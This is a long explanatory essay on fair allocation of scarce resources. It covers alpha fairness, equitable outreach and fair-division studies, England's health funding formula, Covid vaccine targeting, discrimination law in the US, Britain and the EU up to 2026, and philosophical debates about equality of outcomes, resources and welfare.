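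Chen and colleagues worked out when the rule would produce allocation parity in a simple model where everyone in the disadvantaged group starts at the same lower level of welfare and benefits are spread evenly within each group. In one version, the resource is a job interview, which benefits the disadvantaged group somewhat less. If 60% of all candidates are interviewed, the two groups get interviews at equal rates when α is 0.833. At α = 1, a common choice in practice, the disadvantaged group usually gets the resource at a higher rate, so by this standard allocation parity often does too little for them.

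The result changes when the resource can do harm. In a version that represents mortgages, a third of the disadvantaged group would be worse off with a loan. The rule never lends to them, however large α is. If the lender must approve 80% of all applicants, no value of α produces equal approval rates, because equal rates would require harmful loans. As long as the lender can tell whom a loan would hurt, the rule avoids the active harm that Liu and colleagues found when banks had to approve equal shares of each group.

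A weakness of alpha fairness is that its results depend on where the welfare scale starts. The formula requires positive values, and Chen and colleagues suggest adding a constant to everyone's welfare if necessary. But adding 100 points to the figures for Ana and Ben would change their proportional gains to 15% and 20%, and Ben would have priority again at α = 1. An agency would need to justify its scale as well as its choice of α.

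### Repeated outreach to patients

Many programmes allocate resources every month, and each decision affects who remains in the programme to be helped later. *New Approach to Equitable Intervention Planning to Improve Engagement and Outcomes* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2024) simulates an app-based programme for people with type 2 diabetes. Staff can contact only some patients each month. A contact makes a patient less likely to drop out, and a patient who responds is more likely to have healthy blood sugar three months later. Contacting only patients whose blood sugar is high now may do less good over the year than also considering who is likely to respond or drop out.

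Killian and colleagues divided patients into six groups by age and gender and tested two ways of sharing contacts between them. Both build up the monthly budget one contact at a time:

- Maximin gives the next contact to the group with the lowest expected long-term result.
- Nash welfare gives it to the group whose expected result would rise by the largest proportion, with a correction for group size.

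These are the goals that alpha fairness produces at its extreme and at α = 1, applied to groups instead of individuals.

With 300 patients and 30 contacts a month, maximin reduced inequality between the groups to about a quarter of its level under the policy with the best total result. Slightly fewer patients reached healthy blood sugar, and making up that difference would take many more contacts. To get 200 patients to a healthy level, the programme would need about 30 contacts a month under either Nash welfare or the policy with the best total, but about 45 under maximin. Simpler methods, such as contacting high-risk patients at random, would need up to 100, so a fairer policy that also plans ahead can do much better than a common rule of thumb.

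The researchers then changed the data so that contacts barely helped one group. Maximin kept sending contacts to that group because it remained the worst off, and every other group did worse. Nash welfare shifted contacts to groups that would benefit, and its total result was as good as under the policy designed to maximise the total. Maximin is therefore a risky choice for an agency that does not know whether its resource works for the worst-off group.

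The simulation took the usual course of the disease from insurance claims, and dropout rates from a diabetes prevention programme held mostly in person. The researchers had no public data on how much outreach helps, so they assumed that responding to a contact raised a patient's chance of reaching healthy blood sugar by 25%, 50% or 75%, depending on age. Because these differences between age groups were assumed, the price of fairness in a real programme might be higher or lower.

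### Fair division when people start unequal

Boehmer and Kreisel consider people who value the same goods differently. A standard test in fair division is whether anyone would still envy another person's share after one item was removed from it. When everyone starts equal, there is always a way to hand out all the items that passes this test. Boehmer and Kreisel add each person's starting welfare to the comparison and show that passing may then be impossible.

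The paper's example has four identical items and two people. The worse-off person starts at 1 and values each item at 3. The better-off person starts at 10 and values each item at 10. Each person compares their own total with the other's starting level plus the value of all but one of the other's items, using their own valuation. Nobody envies a person who receives nothing.

| Items to worse-off / better-off | Worse-off person's comparison | Better-off person's comparison | Who is envious |
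|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 4 | 1 against 19 | No items to envy | Worse-off |
| 1 / 3 | 4 against 16 | 40 against 1 | Worse-off |
| 2 / 2 | 7 against 13 | 30 against 11 | Worse-off |
| 3 / 1 | 10 against 10 | 20 against 21 | Better-off |
| 4 / 0 | No items to envy | 10 against 31 | Better-off |

The two people disagree about how many items it takes to make up for a poor start. The worse-off person needs three items to get from 1 to 10, but the better-off person would count the same three items as a gain of 30. Even deciding whether an envy-free division exists is NP-complete, so no known method can solve every large case quickly, though the problem is manageable when there are only a few people.

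Boehmer and Kreisel therefore propose a weaker test that some division always passes. Before comparing shares, the better-off person ignores a limited set of items that compensate the other person for starting behind. In the example, the only division that passes gives the worse-off person three items and the better-off person one.

A simple procedure always finds a division that passes. At first, only the people with the lowest starting level take turns choosing their favourite remaining item. People at the next level join once everyone already choosing has reached that level, by their own valuation. In the example, the worse-off person takes three items, which raise their level from 1 to 4, then 7, then 10. The better-off person then joins and takes the last item.

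If worse-off people value every item at least as much as better-off people do, any division that passes the weaker test also passes the stricter one. That assumption may be realistic for ARMMAN's calls to new mothers, since a call can do more for a disengaged mother than for one who already takes part. It is less realistic for loans, or for housing that works less well for one group.

The procedure can also get stuck in the same way as maximin. Suppose two people start at 0 and a third starts at 10. The first person values only one of the 100 items, while the others value every item at 50. If the second person takes the item the first one wants, the remaining items cannot raise the first person to 10, so the third person never gets a turn. The first two divide all the items between them, although the first gets no value from their share.

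## Giving more to the more vulnerable: results and legal limits

Nobody has yet used the Los Angeles pricing policies to house people. But governments have deliberately given more of other resources to places and people at higher risk, as England did with its entire health budget.

### England's health funding formula

The government funds the National Health Service (NHS) from taxation and uses a formula to divide the money between local bodies, which buy care for their residents. The formula has been designed to match money to need since the 1970s. In 1999 ministers added the aim of helping to reduce avoidable inequalities in health, and from 2002 the government used the formula to give deprived areas extra money for this purpose. The local bodies decided how to spend the extra money.

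*The impact of NHS resource allocation policy on health inequalities in England* (Barr, Bambra and Whitehead, 2014) followed 324 local authorities from 2001 to 2011. It measured deaths before the age of 75 from "amenable" causes, which good and timely care can prevent.

| | Most deprived fifth, 2001 / 2011 | Most affluent fifth, 2001 / 2011 | Gap, 2001 / 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS funding per head | £1,074 / £1,938 | £881 / £1,502 | £193 / £436 |
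| Male deaths per 100,000 | 227 / 135 | 131 / 81 | 95 / 54 |
| Female deaths per 100,000 | 137 / 87 | 90 / 59 | 47 / 28 |

The difference in death rates between deprived and affluent areas fell by more than 40% for men and by 40% for women, but the ratio hardly changed. In 2001, men in deprived areas were 72% more likely to die of these causes than men in affluent areas, and in 2011 they were 67% more likely.

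To estimate how much of this was due to money, Barr and colleagues compared each authority with itself over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences between places. They also adjusted for the national trend in deaths and for local incomes and unemployment. In the most deprived fifth, each additional £10 million was associated with 4 fewer male deaths and 1.8 fewer female deaths per 100,000. They found no statistically significant relationship in the two most affluent fifths.

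A 10% rise in funding was associated with a fall of about 1.4% in male deaths and 0.9% in female deaths, with no evidence that this proportional effect varied with deprivation. This is the risk magnification pattern seen in medical trials.

Barr and colleagues calculate that increased funding in deprived areas accounts for 35 of the 41 deaths per 100,000 by which the male gap narrowed, and 16 of the 19 for women. These figures seem to reflect the whole increase in deprived areas, not just the amount by which it exceeded the increase in affluent areas. Funding in the most deprived fifth rose by £865 a head. If the estimate of 4 fewer male deaths per 100,000 for each £10 million means £10 million per 100,000 residents, or £100 a head, this rise gives 8.65 × 4, or about 35. The calculation therefore includes the £621 a head that affluent areas also received.

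On the same estimates, a rise of £621 everywhere would have narrowed the male gap by about 25 deaths per 100,000, if the money had no effect in affluent areas. The extra £240 or so that only deprived areas received would account for about 10 more. Equal increases could therefore have produced most of the narrowing attributed to money, because the money did more good in deprived areas.

The data also describe places rather than people. An authority's death rate can fall because healthier people move in, and the extra care in a deprived area may have gone mainly to its better-off residents. Deprived areas received other help in the same years, including programmes to tackle social exclusion. But evaluations of some of the largest programmes had found no effect on mortality, and adjusting for the areas that got the most support did not change the results much. More reassuringly, funding had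 no significant relationship with deaths that health care cannot prevent. This is reassuring because a hidden cause such as better living conditions would probably have reduced those deaths too.

### Later evidence from England

Currie, Guzman Castillo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating effects of recent changes in NHS resource allocation policy on inequalities*, repeated the analysis for 2007 to 2014, when budgets were tighter. In the most deprived fifth, an extra £500 a head was associated with 13 fewer male deaths per 100,000, compared with the 20 implied by the earlier estimate. For women, it was associated with 7 fewer deaths per 100,000, which was not statistically significant. The female mortality gap narrowed by 9 deaths per 100,000, but the ratio rose slightly.

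Currie and colleagues attribute over half of the narrowing among men to differences in funding. But funding rose by £499 a head in the most deprived fifth of areas and by £471 in the least deprived. At 13 deaths per 100,000 for each £500, that £28 difference would explain less than one death per 100,000, and it is too small to provide much of a test of unequal allocation.

The checks also gave worse results. The relationship was no longer significant when the researchers left out heart disease caused by narrowed arteries. More funding was also associated with fewer male deaths from causes that care is not expected to prevent, so something other than NHS money may have been lowering both these deaths and the ones that care can prevent.

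Comparisons with other places and periods are more favourable. *Primary care and health inequality* compares England with the Canadian province of Ontario. From 2006 onwards, the absolute gap in amenable deaths between richer and poorer areas shrank more in England than in Ontario. The relative gap stayed about the same in England but grew in Ontario. England was also reforming primary care at the time, so the funding formula may explain only part of the difference.

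Barr, Higgerson and Whitehead, in *Investigating the impact of the English health inequalities strategy*, studied the government's wider programme, which included the formula. According to the review *Levelling up health*, the gap in life expectancy between the most deprived areas and the rest of England in 2012 was 1.2 years smaller for men, and 0.6 years smaller for women, than it would have been had earlier trends continued. The gap had been growing before the programme and grew again afterwards.

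### Covid vaccines by age and neighbourhood

When Covid vaccines were scarce, the US government sent doses to states in proportion to population, a rule the health secretary called "fair". This is allocation parity between states. *Errors in Converting Principles to Protocols* criticises the government for keeping to the rule during a wave of infections concentrated in a few states.

Within states, many health departments started with the oldest people, since the risk of death rises steeply with age. Wrigley-Field, Kiang and colleagues (2021), in *Geographically targeted COVID-19 vaccination is more equitable and averts more deaths*, used death certificates from 2020 to work out whom this would protect in California and Minnesota. They excluded care home residents and, where they could, health workers, because both groups already had top priority. The table gives the share of each group's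 Covid deaths that occurred at 75 or over. This is also the share that vaccinating everyone of that age could have prevented if the vaccine always worked.

| Group | California | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| White | 65% | 65% |
| Black | 40% | 33% |
| Latino | 35% | 27% |
| Asian | 61% | 32% |

In California, preventing 65% of white deaths and 40% of Black deaths would leave 35% of white deaths and 60% of Black deaths. The ratio of the Black death rate to the white death rate would rise by about 70%, even though everybody of the same age had the same access.

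Age predicted the risk of dying of Covid well within each group but less well between groups. White Californians aged 65 to 69 died of Covid at a rate of 57 per 100,000, close to the rate for Latinos in their forties. A minimum age of 65 therefore gave some people priority over others at equal or greater risk.

The researchers then tested a rule that combined age with neighbourhood. They sorted areas by deprivation and by whether they were in a major city. Younger residents became eligible if people of their age in that type of area had died at a higher rate than the youngest age group already eligible statewide. This raised the average risk of eligible people by 3% to 9%, depending on the state and the age limit. The rule added few people, so the gain was small and the rule would have used few doses.

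In California, the rule did more to reduce total deaths than to improve racial equality. It only slightly raised the proportion of people of colour among those eligible. The increase was larger in Minnesota.

Some ways of targeting vaccines would have averted fewer deaths per person vaccinated. Suppose California had vaccinated 65-to-69-year-olds plus all adults in the 500 neighbourhoods with the most Covid deaths. If this had only added younger residents to those vaccinated, the deaths averted per 100,000 people vaccinated would have fallen from 158 to 145, because many of those residents were at low risk. If it had also made older residents of those neighbourhoods 50% more likely to get vaccinated, for instance through home visits, the figure would have risen to 185.

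Lowering the age limit for everyone, as some states did partly to help minorities, was a poor way to reach the people most at risk. Californians eligible under a statewide limit of 60 had an average death rate of 145 per 100,000, compared with 222 under a limit of 70 with an exception for people over 60 in high-risk areas.

All these results are projections from deaths in 2020, not counts of lives saved. Wrigley-Field and colleagues did not model how vaccination slows the spread of infection, and they note that being eligible is only one step towards getting a dose.

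### Treating people differently by race in the United States

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which is applying a neutral rule that disproportionately harms one group. A housing agency that gives everyone the same vulnerability survey, on which Black applicants tend to score lower, may be causing a disparate impact. If it adds points to Black applicants' scores, that is disparate treatment.

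When a government treats people differently by race, courts apply "strict scrutiny", a test that few policies pass. The government has to show that it has a compelling reason and that the policy uses race no more than necessary.

In 2021, Congress gave restaurants owned by women, veterans and members of certain racial groups priority for pandemic grants from a limited fund. A federal appeals court blocked the priorities based on race and sex that May. It held that the government needed evidence of specific past discrimination that it had helped cause, and that general disadvantage in society was not enough.

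In December 2021, New York's health department advised doctors to count being non-white or Hispanic as a risk factor when deciding who should get scarce Covid drugs. Federal courts dismissed two challenges to the guidance because the plaintiffs could not show that it had harmed them, so no court decided whether it was lawful. Minnesota and Utah removed race from their own scoring systems for allocating the drugs in January 2022.

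In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The majority found the universities' goals too vague to measure, objected that preferring some applicants disadvantaged others, and saw no end point for the preferences. It also wrote that, outside university admissions, the Court had previously accepted only two compelling reasons for a government to use race: remedying specific, identified violations of the law and preventing serious danger in prisons.

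An agency trying to close an outcome gap could answer some of these objections, since the gap is measurable and the policy could end when it closed. But giving a flat to one applicant because of race still denies it to another, and a gap in homelessness is not by itself a specific violation. The parity policies that Tang and colleagues designed for Los Angeles set different thresholds for different racial groups, so they would very probably face strict scrutiny and fail it. A rule such as alpha fairness, which gives priority to anyone with poor prospects regardless of race, would be much easier to defend.

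### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Disparate-impact law, the other half of American discrimination law, has changed quickly since 2025. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in employment in 1971, and Congress wrote them into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. The Court allowed them in housing by five votes to four in 2015, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD proposes to remove its Fair Housing Act disparate impact rule* (2026) recounts.

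Hospitals, schools and homelessness agencies that take federal money also come under Title VI of the same Act. Title VI forbids only intentional discrimination, but for more than 50 years federal regulations extended it to neutral policies with unequal effects. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals could not sue under those regulations, which left enforcement to federal agencies.

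None of this law required equal rates. An employer or landlord could keep a practice with unequal effects by showing a good enough reason for it, unless a less harmful practice would work just as well.

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability. Its text, in Ballotpedia's *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), describes equal treatment under the law as guaranteeing "equality of opportunity, not equal outcomes". This wording can mislead, because many disparate-impact cases are about allocation, such as who gets the job or the flat, rather than what happens afterwards. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), agencies were to give such cases low priority, and the Attorney General was to repeal or amend the Title VI regulations. In *Trump's Executive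 Order*, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil rights groups, argues that the order is based on a misunderstanding of the law.

The Department of Justice (2025) ended disparate-impact liability under its own Title VI regulations in December 2025. The Department of Commerce (2026) did the same in April 2026, and the Department of Transportation (2026) in June. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Education (2026) followed in July, as did the Department of Labor, according to HR Dive. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates intentional discrimination.

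Employment and housing law rest on statutes and court rulings, which agencies cannot undo. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch, issued an opinion on how the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission applies Title VII's disparate-impact provisions. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), the Office found the Commission's current interpretation unconstitutional, partly because it pressed employers to make decisions by race. Workers can still bring their own claims, and state laws still apply. In January, HUD (2026) proposed removing its disparate-impact rules for housing, but this would not overturn the 2015 ruling.

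As of December 2026, a homelessness agency in Los Angeles is unlikely to face federal enforcement under Title VI if a neutral scoring system produces unequal results, though it could still face claims under the Fair Housing Act or California law. But giving priority by race to correct those results would carry a serious legal risk.

### Britain and the European Union

British law makes a similar distinction but is less restrictive. Under the Equality Act 2010, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, and is generally unlawful whatever the motive. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when that rule puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is lawful only if it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

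Section 158 of the Act also permits "positive action". If an organisation reasonably thinks that people who share a characteristic suffer a disadvantage connected to it, or have different needs, it may take proportionate steps to help them. The Supreme Court applied this to housing in 2020. A charity in the London borough of Hackney reserved its homes for Orthodox Jews, and a mother of four who was not Jewish challenged the policy after waiting a long time for a suitable home. The court upheld the policy, partly because members of the community faced particular difficulties in finding housing and the charity owned only about 1% of the borough's social housing. A council that reserved most of its homes for one group would find the policy much harder to justify.

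Legislation in 2012 required NHS England, which distributed the health budget, to have regard to the need to reduce inequalities in both access to care and outcomes. Barr and colleagues report that NHS England rejected a new formula that year because it would have moved money towards areas with better health, contrary to its responsibilities on inequality. But the duty did not require any particular allocation, and the formula adopted the following year still gave deprived areas less weight than the existing pattern of funding did.

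The European Union's Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers employment, health care, education and housing. It prohibits direct discrimination, and permits neutral rules that disadvantage an ethnic group only if they are appropriate and necessary for a legitimate aim. Article 5 allows member states to adopt measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin, but does not require them to.

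The EU's Court of Justice has set limits on positive action mostly in cases about women's employment. In 1995 it rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men wherever women were under-represented. Two years later it accepted a similar rule that let employers choose a man if reasons specific to him outweighed the preference for women. An algorithm that gave one group absolute priority would look more like the rule the court rejected.

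### Area as a stand-in for group membership

An agency that cannot allocate by race can often allocate by a characteristic that is more common in one group, such as living in a deprived area. This can narrow the gap between groups at most as much as allocating by race would, and how close it comes depends largely on how residentially segregated the groups are.

Take the first worked example again, with 1,000 people in each group and a resource that halves risk. If 60% of A and 20% of B live in deprived areas, and the agency holds a lottery for its 300 units among the residents of those areas, 225 units go to A and 75 to B. The gap in harm is 16.25 points, compared with 18.5 under an equal split and 14 if every unit goes to A. The area rule therefore recovers half of what group membership would achieve. For groups of equal size, if risk within each group is the same everywhere, the proportion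 recovered is:

[d(A) − d(B)] / [d(A) + d(B)]

Here d(g) is the fraction of group g that lives in deprived areas. If the fractions were 50% and 40%, the area rule would recover only 11%.

In the vaccination study, prioritising people by area in California identified those at high risk about as well as prioritising all people of colour. Prioritising Latinos, the group at highest risk there, would have done better. In Minnesota, race identified high-risk people better than area did.

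The rule in the example gives the 400 members of A who live elsewhere no chance of help. Wrigley-Field and colleagues point out that people without secure housing are also hard to reach by address, which is a problem for a homelessness agency. The agency could use a person's last settled address instead, if its records are good enough.

Area rules can also benefit people they were not meant for. Placing a clinic in a poor neighbourhood does not guarantee that residents will get the appointments. In February 2021 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that people in other parts of the city were using vaccine access codes meant for Black and Latino communities. Larger areas make the problem worse because they mix rich and poor residents. Wrigley-Field and colleagues used census tracts, which usually follow recognisable neighbourhood boundaries, and warn that their results may not hold for zip codes,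 which California used.

American courts have mostly accepted area rules, but a court may treat a neutral criterion as racial discrimination if a government chose it because of its racial effect, not merely despite it. For 2021, Boston filled most places at its selective public schools by ranking pupils within each zip code, starting with the poorest zip codes. Parents argued that the aim was to change the schools' racial make-up. A federal appeals court upheld the plan in 2023, partly because white and Asian pupils still won more than their share of places. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later, with two justices dissenting.

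The Justice Department has taken a stricter position than the courts. In July 2025, it issued guidance warning organisations that receive federal money against using neutral criteria as substitutes for race. The law firm Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* notes that this guidance recommended checking the racial impact of neutral criteria, which is in tension with the department's later decision to end liability for such impacts.

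Wrigley-Field and colleagues used an index built from 17 measures of education, employment, housing and poverty. They avoided the better-known Social Vulnerability Index because it includes an area's racial composition. An agency's choice of areas is easier to defend legally if it is based on documented risk, such as past deaths or evictions, and if the agency would make the same choice were the residents of another race.

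In Britain, poverty is not a protected characteristic, so favouring deprived areas is not direct discrimination. A funding formula that does so could still indirectly disadvantage a protected group. Affluent parts of England tend to have older populations, and critics of the NHS formula argued that it gave too little weight to age. If such a formula were challenged as indirect age discrimination, the government would have to show that it was a proportionate way to reduce deaths. The EU's Court of Justice has also held that a rule applied to a whole district can amount to ethnic discrimination. The 2015 case concerned a Bulgarian company that had put electricity meters six metres up in a mostly Roma district and at normal height elsewhere. The court held that a shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma could also bring a complaint.

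## The moral case for each kind of equality

The law limits how an agency may close a gap between groups, but it doesn't settle whether the agency should want to close it. Philosophers and economists have long debated the broader question of what people who value equality should want to make equal. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, argues against equalising goods because people differ in health, climate, working conditions and body size, so the same goods give them very different lives.

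### Equal goods and equal lives

Sen's main example compares a disabled person with somebody who gets twice as much satisfaction from any given income. Suppose the two share 100 units of income. The other person's satisfaction is the square root of their income, and the disabled person's is half the square root of theirs.

| Aim | Income, disabled / other | Satisfaction, disabled / other | Total satisfaction |
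|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total satisfaction | 20 / 80 | 2.2 / 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Equal income | 50 / 50 | 3.5 / 7.1 | 10.6 |
| Equal satisfaction | 80 / 20 | 4.5 / 4.5 | 8.9 |

A utilitarian, who cares only about total satisfaction, would give the disabled person the least income. Sen objects that this person would be worse off in two ways, with a smaller income and less satisfaction from any given amount.

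Equal income is the counterpart of allocation parity. The philosopher John Rawls defended a related view, which judges people's positions by their share of "primary goods" such as liberties, opportunities and income. His rule would give the disabled person neither more nor less because of the disability. Sen calls this focus on goods a kind of fetishism, because goods matter for what they do for people.

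Sen proposes that people should have equal "basic capabilities", such as being able to move about, eat properly, have clothes and shelter, and take part in the life of the community. He also rejects equal satisfaction as a goal, because a disabled person who is cheerful by nature, or who expects little from life, may be as content as anyone else and would then get no extra help with getting around, despite still needing it. By the capability standard, a homelessness agency should ask whether people can keep a home, however satisfied they say they are.

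Sen notes that one could still choose to equalise capabilities, maximise their total or put the worst-off person first. He criticises giving the worst-off person absolute priority, because then neither the size of the gains and losses nor the number of people who lose makes any difference. Under this rule, welfare levels of 3 and 2 are better than levels of 4 and 1, and also better than 10 and 1. Letting a worse-off person take priority over only one better-off person at a time does not solve the problem, because under standard conditions, Sen reports, this limited rule logically implies the unlimited one. The maximin policy for diabetes outreach also gave no weight to the size of the gains, and kept contacting patients whom the contacts barely helped.

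### Handicaps and expensive tastes

Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, prefers equality of resources. He imagines a wealthy man writing a will for several children, including one who is blind, a playboy with expensive tastes, and a poet with humble needs. If the father wants his children to be equally well off, he has to leave more to the blind child, which seems right, but also more to the playboy. Most people would deny that someone who needs champagne to be happy deserves more than someone who is happy with beer.

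Dworkin also doubts that we can compare how successful people's lives are without first deciding what a fair share of resources would be. In his example, Jack and Jill have similar health, work, resources and enjoyment, but Jill considers her life less successful because her standards are higher. He thinks this is no reason to transfer money from Jack to Jill. On his account, the comparison should depend on how much each of them can reasonably regret, and nobody can reasonably regret lacking an unfairly large share of resources.

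These arguments are weaker against outcome parity as agencies use it. Losing a home or dying of breast cancer is bad for nearly everyone, and wanting to avoid it is hardly an expensive taste. The arguments matter more when an outcome depends partly on what people want, such as when a patient turns down a treatment because of its side effects.

Equality of resources does not require equal rates of receipt. Cohen (1989) explains in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* that Dworkin counts people's mental and physical capacities among their resources, so a disabled person starts with less and should get more to make up for it. *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) summarises the aim as a distribution that is "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive". The distribution may reflect people's decisions about how to work, save and spend, but not the abilities they were born with.

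Dworkin imagines an insurance market to settle how much a disabled person should receive. Lecture notes from Pomona College's course *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2017) explain the idea. We ask how much cover the average person would buy against a condition if nobody knew who had it. The state then collects the premiums and pays that amount to everyone who has the condition. Suppose the average person would buy £20,000 of cover, and 3% of group A and 1% of group B have the condition. The state would pay an average of £600 per member of group A and £200 per member of group B. Allocation parity would fail, but resources would be equal in Dworkin's sense.

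A later version of the notes, Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2023), raises two objections. The disabled person never chose this insurance, so it is unclear why its terms should bind them. The average policy might also pay too little to cover their food, clothing and housing.

### Choice and luck

Cohen agrees that nobody else should have to pay for a taste that someone deliberately cultivated. His reason is that the person chose it. He thinks we should compensate people for disadvantages they could not avoid, whether these affect their resources or their welfare.

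Cohen's example is a man whose legs are paralysed and whose arms move easily but hurt badly afterwards. Egalitarians would give him a wheelchair without asking whether he was unhappy, so welfare cannot be all that matters. They would also give him an expensive drug for the pain, although he can move his arms better than most people, so the capacities that Dworkin counts as resources cannot be all that matters either. Cohen calls his own aim "equal access to advantage", and admits he has no systematic account of what counts as an advantage.

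Cohen and Dworkin also disagree about tastes that people did not choose. In one example, Paul loves photography, which he cannot afford, and has always hated fishing, which he can. Cohen would subsidise Paul's photography, and Dworkin would not. According to *Welfare Luck Egalitarianism and Expensive Tastes* (2015), several egalitarians have accused Dworkin of confusing the distinction between resources and welfare with the distinction between luck and choice. Dworkin later replied that compensating people only for unchosen losses of welfare amounts to equality of welfare.

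Cohen's test is whether a person could have avoided a disadvantage or could overcome it now. Someone who can overcome it may ask for help doing so, but usually not for permanent compensation. Cohen argues that access to advantage should be equal, and he treats severe disadvantage as a fairly reliable sign that it is not. On this view, a gap in homelessness between two groups is evidence of injustice, but closing it completely could go too far if part of it reflected choices people made with equally good options.

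### Equal access, need and health

Health services often promise equal access, treatment according to need and equal health. In a 1993 article, *Equity and Equality in Health and Health Care*, the economists Anthony Culyer and Adam Wagstaff argued that these goals generally conflict. They defined a patient's need as the amount of care it would take to achieve every improvement that care can bring. A very ill patient whom no treatment can help has no need in this sense. Homelessness agencies usually use "need" to mean instead how much danger a person is in without help.

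Suppose a health service has £6,000 to spend on two patients, and each £1,000 of care adds 5 points to either patient's health on a 100-point scale. One patient starts at 40 and can reach at most 60. The other starts at 50 and can reach at most 90. If a patient's need is the cost of reaching their maximum, their needs are £4,000 and £8,000.

| Principle | Spending, less / more healthy patient | Health afterwards | Gap |
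|---|---|---|---|
| Equal access, if both use all the care on offer | £3,000 / £3,000 | 55 / 65 | 10 |
| In proportion to need | £2,000 / £4,000 | 50 / 70 | 20 |
| Equal health | £4,000 / £2,000 | 60 / 60 | 0 |

Equal access leaves the original gap of 10 points unchanged. Spending in proportion to need doubles it, because the healthier patient has more room to improve. Culyer and Wagstaff concluded that equal health should take precedence, and that a health service should distribute care to get as close to it as feasible. All three ways of dividing care produce the same total improvement here. If care did more for the healthier patient, equalising health would make the total improvement smaller.

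### Levelling down and the priority view

Anyone who values equal outcomes has to say whether it matters how they come about. In his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit set out the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one respect, because sighted people would no longer be better off than blind people. Many people do not think this would be an improvement in any respect, since nobody would gain from it.

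Egalitarians can reply that equality is one value among several. Cohen, for instance, claims only that people should be as equal as other values allow. Someone who takes this position can believe that inequality is bad and that blinding people would be terrible overall.

Parfit described an alternative, the priority view, which says that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are, regardless of how well off anyone else is. In his analogy, people at high altitudes find it harder to breathe, but they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. A person who holds this view would never withhold help from one group merely to match another. Weighted goals such as alpha fairness express a similar idea as a formula.

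Under both the priority view and outcome parity, an agency with too few units would often start by giving more to the group at higher risk. The two views lead to different allocations if that group benefits much less from the resource. An agency that wanted only parity would keep moving units to the higher-risk group until the gap closed or the units ran out. Under the priority view, it would stop once other people's losses outweighed the higher-risk group's gains, even after giving extra weight to gains for people who are worse off.

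### Raising the worse-off group without lowering the other

Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell applied the levelling-down objection to computer science in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). A parity constraint requires only that two groups' rates match, so a model can satisfy it by doing worse for one group. Suppose a screening model detects 90% of cancers in white patients and 70% in Black patients, and its developers cannot improve the second figure. They could still achieve parity by making the model miss 20 more cancers for every 100 white patients with cancer, which would help no Black patient. Mittelstadt and his co-authors found that fair machine learning researchers generally did not do the measurement and analysis needed to justify such losses.

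Some propose minimum rates instead of equal ones. For example, developers might require a model to detect at least 80% of cancers in every group, and work on it until it does. They would have no reason to lower the detection rate for a group already above the minimum.

The equivalent for an agency is a maximum rate of harm in each group. In the earlier example, strict parity meant withholding help from 167 high-risk people in B. A maximum of 39%, A's rate, would let the agency help all 167.

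A maximum of this kind prevents pointless losses but not all losses. If the agency has only 300 units, each one it moves to A is one that somebody in B does not get. This is redistribution rather than levelling down, because somebody gains, but the agency has to justify it to the person who loses. To help A without making anyone in B worse off, the agency would need more units or better results from the existing ones. A maximum also permits a large gap between the groups, provided both rates are below it. If the agency reduced B's rate to 10% and left A's at 39%, it would still meet the standard.

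### Unequal tools and fair decisions

Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, defend the use of algorithms that work better for disadvantaged patients. Their example is a model that judges the severity of knee pain from X-rays. Doctors usually grade these X-rays on a 1960s scale developed on white British patients, which explains little of the greater pain that Black patients report. Researchers trained the new model on a more diverse set of American patients, a fifth of them Black, and it explained much more of this difference. Grote and Keeling assume for the sake of argument that the model is more accurate for Black patients than for white patients.

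Suppose a doctor judges 70% of Black patients and 90% of white patients correctly, while a model judges 90% of Black patients and 70% of white patients correctly. Grote and Keeling estimate that averaging their judgements would give 80% accuracy for both groups. If the doctor defers to the model when the doctor is unsure and the model is confident, accuracy could reach 90% for both. This depends on the doctor and the model each being more confident when they are more likely to be right.

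Sending every Black patient to the model and every white patient to the doctor would also produce 90% accuracy for both groups. Grote and Keeling reject this arrangement because it could be degrading to Black patients and would give the doctor no reason to confront his or her biases. Equal results are therefore not enough to make a procedure acceptable.

Grote and Keeling conclude that doctors may use a biased algorithm if the final decisions are fair. This supports looking beyond a single stage of a process, such as how many units each group receives. But the final decision they have in mind is a diagnosis or a recommended treatment. Two groups could receive equally accurate diagnoses and still end up with unequal health, so someone who thinks that results are what matter would have to go further than they do.

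### From individuals to group averages

Most of these arguments are about what individuals deserve, whereas parity compares groups. Suppose everyone in B has a 40% risk of harm, while half of A has an 80% risk and the other half has none. Both groups average 40%, but everyone at the highest risk is in A. Closing a gap can also mean helping the wrong person first. If A has the higher average risk, a policy that favours its members could help someone in A with a 10% risk before someone in B with a 60% risk.

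Group averages can still be good evidence about individuals' claims. Dworkin notes that officials may know little about particular citizens but enough in general to justify an adjustment such as a special tax allowance. A large gap between racial groups is also harder to attribute to personal choice than a gap between two people, because nobody chooses their race. By Cohen's standard, such a gap suggests that many members of the worse-off group lack access to something, though it does not show which ones.

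Some complaints are primarily about how a group is treated. Grote and Keeling describe a patient who objects that bias has made diagnoses less accurate for people of the patient's race. An unequal result with some other cause would not support that complaint.

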